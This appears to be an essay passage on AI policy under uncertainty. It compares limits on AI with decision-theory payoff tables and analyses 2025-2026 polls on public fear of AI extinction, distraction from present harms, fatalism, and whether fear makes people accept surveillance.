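People still have to make decisions about AI, and doing nothing is one of them. The table compares three imagined policies on a scale from 0, where the future loses all its value, to 100. A policy's regret is how far it scores below the best policy in the table in the same situation.

| Policy | If AI would stay under control | If AI would escape control | Worst result | Largest regret |
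|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on AI | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A permanent ban enforced by a world authority | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Temporary limits with regular review | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

If the chance of escape is 10 per cent, the expected value is 90 with no limits, 75 with temporary limits and 40 with the ban. Someone who maximises expected value would choose no limits if the chance of escape is below 40 per cent, temporary limits if it is between 40 and 80 per cent, and the ban if it is above 80 per cent.

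These thresholds depend on the invented payoffs. If temporary limits lower the payoff by only 2 points when AI turns out to be safe, they are worth having whenever the chance of escape is above about 6 per cent. The policy could then depend on whether the estimate is 5 or 10 per cent, and surveys are far too imprecise to distinguish between the two.

Someone who wants to avoid the worst case would choose the ban, since it never scores below 40. This rule needs no probabilities, but someone following it would therefore choose the ban even if the chance of escape were one in a billion. The choice also depends on which bad outcomes people remember to include. If a tyrant might capture the world authority and reduce the future's value to 5, the ban would no longer be the safest choice.

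The rule of least regret selects temporary limits, which fall no more than 20 points short of the best policy in either situation. An odd weakness of the rule is that its choice can change when somebody proposes a policy that nobody will adopt. Suppose the proposal is an emergency programme worth 10 if AI would stay under control and 95 if it would escape. The rule rejects the programme because its largest regret is 90. But the programme raises the best possible result if AI would escape, so the largest regret of temporary limits rises to 65, while that of the ban stays at 60. The rule then selects the ban.

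Lempert and his colleagues use an approach similar to least regret. They test a policy against a great many possible futures, look for those in which it fails badly, and change it to cope with them. Users of the method do not have to agree in advance on which future is most likely.

Temporary limits are attractive for the same reason. Suppose one person puts the chance of escape at 5 per cent and so prefers no limits, while another puts it at 90 per cent and so prefers the ban. By the first person's estimate, temporary limits score 17.5 points below the best policy and the ban scores 55 below. By the second person's estimate, temporary limits score 5 points below the best policy and having no limits scores 30 below. Each would much rather accept temporary limits than the other's first choice, and both may learn something before the next review.

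People who disagree about values have a reason to keep options open, since the future could still turn out to suit any of them. But MacAskill points out that it could also suit people they fear. A democracy that refuses to entrench its values leaves room for a later fascist government to entrench different ones. Some people would therefore want permanent protection for elections or free speech, even if they wanted almost everything else to remain open.

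Temporary limits also have to stay temporary. With an even chance of turning into the permanent ban, they are worth 60 if AI would stay under control and 35 if it would escape. Their largest regret is then 40, no better than having no limits. An authority that can secure its power for only ten years might use those years to prevent the review.

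## What the public fears, and what that fear does

Voters influence whether governments adopt limits on AI and whether they later lift them. By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters they worried about AI and human survival. Far fewer thought extinction was likely, and hardly any ranked AI among the issues they cared about most.

### The polls of September and October 2026

Several pollsters questioned Americans about AI in the second half of September, after weeks of alarming news. The attack on Hugging Face had become public that summer, and Amodei had just called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also reports that a researcher at Anthropic resigned because he feared AI might wipe out humanity, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. The article covers a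 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 69 per cent had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A Russian report on the poll, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, adds that 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent saw none.

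CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most were worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more about people using it to do harm.

Quinnipiac University asked about human survival in more cautious terms. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When they had to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a version of agency reports published by the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News.

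A few weeks later, from 9 to 13 October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about a list of possible risks, though only half the sample answered some of the questions. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's account carried by The Pulse of NH, reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

These results look contradictory when they appear together with some earlier ones.

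| Who answered, and when | What they judged | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britons, December 2025 | AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | Very or somewhat concerned | 75% |
| Americans, late September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Americans, mid-September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Moderate or higher | 63% |
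| The same Americans | The same risk | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
| Americans, June 2025 | AI will cause the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
| Americans, October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
| American voters, May and June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

### Why the figures differ so much

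Most of the differences could arise even if everyone held the same opinions. Being concerned about a risk is different from thinking it likely. A parent who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that AI will kill her children may be very concerned, while somebody who thinks extinction is likely in 500 years may hardly care. A headline that 73 per cent of Americans are concerned therefore doesn't mean that 73 per cent expect a catastrophe, or even that they think one is more likely than the median AI researcher does.

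The wording of the question matters too. Almost any powerful technology "could potentially threaten" human survival, and people can agree with this without thinking that it will. YouGov asked Britons a similar question in December 2025, nine months before the September news, and 75 per cent were concerned. When YouGov asked Americans in June 2025 about AI "causing the end of the human race", only 43 per cent were concerned. The two countries may differ, but Quinnipiac's high figure is probably due more to its wording than to the events of September.

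Pollsters can also produce very different headlines from the same answers by choosing where to divide the scale. Politico's poll could be reported as "63 per cent see at least a moderate risk", "37 per cent see at least a significant risk" or "17 per cent are almost certain". The 37 per cent figure is close to the 33 per cent who saw a high risk in October, so the two polls may have measured much the same opinion.

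The 17 per cent are harder to interpret. The question had no deadline, so some of them might think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity eventually, perhaps in thousands of years. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI. Researchers could separate these groups by also asking for a percentage and a date, although many people find very small probabilities hard to express.

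Comparable figures are too scarce to treat the September polls as a sudden change of opinion. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys of opinion about AI give only a snapshot. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans expected more harm in March 2026, 11 points more than a year earlier. In September the figure was 53 per cent. This kind of pessimism had therefore grown before warnings about extinction filled the news, and those warnings did not increase it further. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose slightly, from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September.

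The best trend data on fear of extinction come from YouGov, which has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. In November 2023, about 43 per cent were very or somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). The figure was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. Polls of this size have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the rise from March to June is only just larger than chance might produce. Despite rapid progress in AI, the public was about as worried in June 2025 as in November 2023.

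By September 2026 the parties' supporters differed more in how much they worried about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent of liberals in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The October poll shows a similar gap, with 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", and many voters take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already trust. Liberals may also have become more worried because they distrusted the president who would be in charge of AI.

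The political division may be fairly new, or it may apply mostly to fears of extinction. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, examined 16 worries about AI and found no significant link between politics and overall concern. Together, the personal characteristics in its model explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how worried people were. Familiarity with AI does not seem to reassure people. In an older YouGov poll, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them.

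### What people think is more likely than extinction

In the October poll, extinction ranked last among the reported risks. Some 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs, and 54 per cent of it increasing economic inequality. Sixty-two per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, the result most relevant to gradual disempowerment. Among adults under 50, the figure was 67 per cent.

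Surveillance and manipulation also worry more people than extinction does. When YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 76 per cent about government surveillance. Only 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics asked adults in June 2026 how AI might affect them for the worse, and 81 per cent mentioned difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77 per cent the use of their data without consent and 63 per cent cybercrime (ONS, 2026).

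These lists let people agree that something is dangerous when they might never have thought of it themselves. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask people in the UK more open questions, 32 per cent brought up misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26 per cent raised ethics and fairness. YouGov quotes a man from the north-west of England who thought increasingly sophisticated manipulation of news and social media would "all end in chaos". During the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, when British newspapers were full of warnings about human survival, only 18 per cent of Britons said AI first made them think of survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 50 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

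Even when people think about extinction, they often think of causes other than AI. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

Most of the poll questions concern how likely a harm is or how much it worries someone, so the answers don't show that people care less about extinction than about hacked computers. A sensible person could think that AI will almost certainly destroy jobs and probably won't destroy humanity, but that the danger to humanity matters more. To find out what people would prioritize, pollsters have to make them choose between dangers.

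*The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI. Expecting AI to cause human extinction apparently made very little difference to whether voters treated AI as a political priority.

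"Don't care" in the title may be too harsh, since some voters may expect extinction so far in the future that rent and hospitals seem more urgent, and others may think no politician can prevent it. But the result is a good reason to doubt that everyone who calls extinction likely in a poll believes it the way they believe prices will rise.

People who worry about AI tend to expect other people to cause the harm. The majority who told Quinnipiac that they feared human misuse more than autonomous agents could have had criminals, terrorists, companies or governments in mind. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent thought that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a Gallup survey in which nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments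 would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. These fears are closer to Hadshar's account of concentrated power than to a takeover by a superintelligence. However, none of the questions was about whether citizens might lose the ability to remove their rulers, so the answers are little guide to how many people accept the stronger claim that such rule could last for ever.

Worry about AI is also common outside the United States. Politico's pollsters questioned 12,407 people in six countries, and in five of them around half the public probably wanted to pause AI development: 50.8 per cent in Britain, 50.2 in Canada, 48.3 in France, 47.7 in the United States and 45.1 in Germany. 72news.ru, which reports these figures, describes them as the shares who see dangers in AI, but the American figure matches the 48 per cent who wanted a pause and is well below the 63 per cent who saw at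 least a moderate risk. Spain appears to have been less worried, with 39.8 per cent in favour of continuing.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics such as Müller and Spielkamp fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025.

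Researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various dangers.

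The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about others. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Likewise, in the October 2026 poll, taken after several weeks of prominent warnings about extinction, more than twice as many Americans saw a high risk of hacking as saw a high risk of extinction.

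The experiments have clear limits. Reading a few headlines is very different from hearing about extinction for months, and people can say they are extremely concerned about everything, while a legislature has to choose what to work on. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends eight on superintelligence, only two remain for discrimination in hiring, however concerned its members are about both. A foundation with a fixed budget has the same problem. Müller and Spielkamp complained mainly about money and political attention, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure.

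Recent laws offer mixed evidence on whether warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms. Laws like those in California, New York and Illinois hardly address slower social harms, as critics who fear distraction would expect. But American states have also passed many laws against deepfakes, and the warnings may have helped by drawing legislators' attention to AI in the first place. Researchers could test for distraction by comparing how legislatures and funders divided their time and money before and after bursts of publicity about extinction, such as the one in September 2026. If spending to address present harms fell in the following year while spending on AI as a whole stayed level, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

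### Anxiety, fatalism and action

Fear might lead people to campaign, or make them miserable without changing anything. In some of the best-known cases, individuals have made large sacrifices because of their fear. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around, and the researcher at Anthropic quit his job. But these people spend their working lives thinking about AI and are very unlike most people who answer polls.

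People can be concerned about AI without being afraid of it, as many are about antibiotic resistance. In a King's College London survey from April 2026, presented in slides by Simperl (2026), 41 per cent of people in the UK agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". That is far fewer than the 75 per cent of Britons who had told YouGov four months earlier that they were concerned about a threat to humanity.

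King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (July 2026) reported that 42 per cent of people deliberately limited how much they used AI. Their reasons were mostly about privacy and security, so they seem to be responding more to surveillance than to the risk of extinction. In the October poll, 72 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their own community, but people can oppose one because of noise, whatever they think about superintelligence.

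Research on climate change gives some idea of what fear about humanity's future could do to people who take it seriously. For a 2021 study in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed. Over 45 per cent said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 39 per cent were hesitant to have children. These figures are based on the participants' own accounts of their feelings. People who are already anxious may worry more about the climate, and those who hesitate to have children at 20 may still have them later. AI might also cause less distress than climate change, because people cannot yet point to anything like a heatwave or a burned forest and blame it on superintelligence.

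The history of nuclear weapons suggests that most people can live with a terrible threat by seldom thinking about it. In a 1987 review, the psychologist Susan Fiske found that ordinary Americans expected a nuclear war to be horrific, but rarely worried about one or did anything to prevent it. Activists differed in believing that political action could work. They made themselves heard without needing a majority when about a million people marched against nuclear weapons in New York on 12 June 1982. If AI follows the same pattern, the 2 per cent of voters who expect extinction and make AI a priority could matter more than the 73 per cent who are concerned.

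Fiske's finding about activists agrees with experiments on frightening messages, most of which concern health. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on such messages, covering more than 27,000 people, in *Psychological Bulletin*. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The messages worked better when they included something effective people could do, and when they recommended a single action instead of a repeated one. A warning about AI might therefore persuade people to sign a petition more easily than to spend years pressing for a treaty. A warning that extinction is nearly certain could work less well, since it leaves people little they can hope to achieve.

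So far the public seems more inclined to demand caution than to be fatalistic. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent of Americans said companies should slow down, and another 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The experts who build AI are not obviously more relaxed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. But supporting a slowdown in a poll takes no effort, and Jain's figures suggest that few voters had based their vote on the issue.

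### Whether frightened people accept surveillance and strong leaders

Thiel argues that warnings of extinction, which are meant to protect humanity's future, could help to ruin it if fear made people willing to accept permanent surveillance. The best evidence about how fear affects support for civil liberties comes from responses to terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from about 50 to about 90 per cent within two weeks.

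Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks and published the results in 2004. People who felt more threatened generally supported civil liberties less. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up liberty for security, however threatened they felt.

Leonie Huddy and colleagues (2005) found that Americans who thought another attack was likely tended to support the government's measures against terrorism at home and abroad, while those who felt very anxious were less supportive of military action and less approving of the president. So even after a deadly attack, fear did not push everyone towards a strong leader. Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister's experiments in *Democracy at Risk* (2009) are more worrying, because reminders of terrorism made people less tolerant and more willing to restrict civil liberties.

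It is unclear whether fear of AI has the same effects. After a terrorist attack, people can see the government as their protector and the attackers as outsiders. But many people who fear AI fear the companies that build it and the officials who might use it. In September, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in October 49 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI. If Davis and Silver's finding applies, this distrust should make people reluctant to give sweeping powers to AI companies or either party.

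People also seem to want limits on AI companies rather than on ordinary citizens. About 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. People can support such standards and still oppose cameras in every street. However, these polls were taken before any attack by AI had killed large numbers of people, and trust in governments can rise very quickly after a disaster, as it did in 2001. After an engineered epidemic, people who now distrust officials might welcome their protection.

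An experiment could test at least the milder form of this effect. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three articles, about extinction from AI, AI fraud or gardening. Everyone would then say whether they supported inspecting data centres, letting the police use AI to read private messages, and allowing a president to postpone an election during an AI emergency. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 40 to 45 per cent. If the extinction article raised support only for inspecting data centres, people would be responding to the danger fairly precisely. If it also raised support for reading messages and postponing elections, Thiel's fear would look more reasonable.

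The researchers should ask again about the same powers, this time with an expiry date. If support were much lower for permanent powers than for temporary ones, that would suggest that frightened people still want to be able to change their minds. The researchers should also question everyone again a few months later, because a willingness to give up elections would be much less dangerous if it faded within an afternoon than if it lasted until the next vote.
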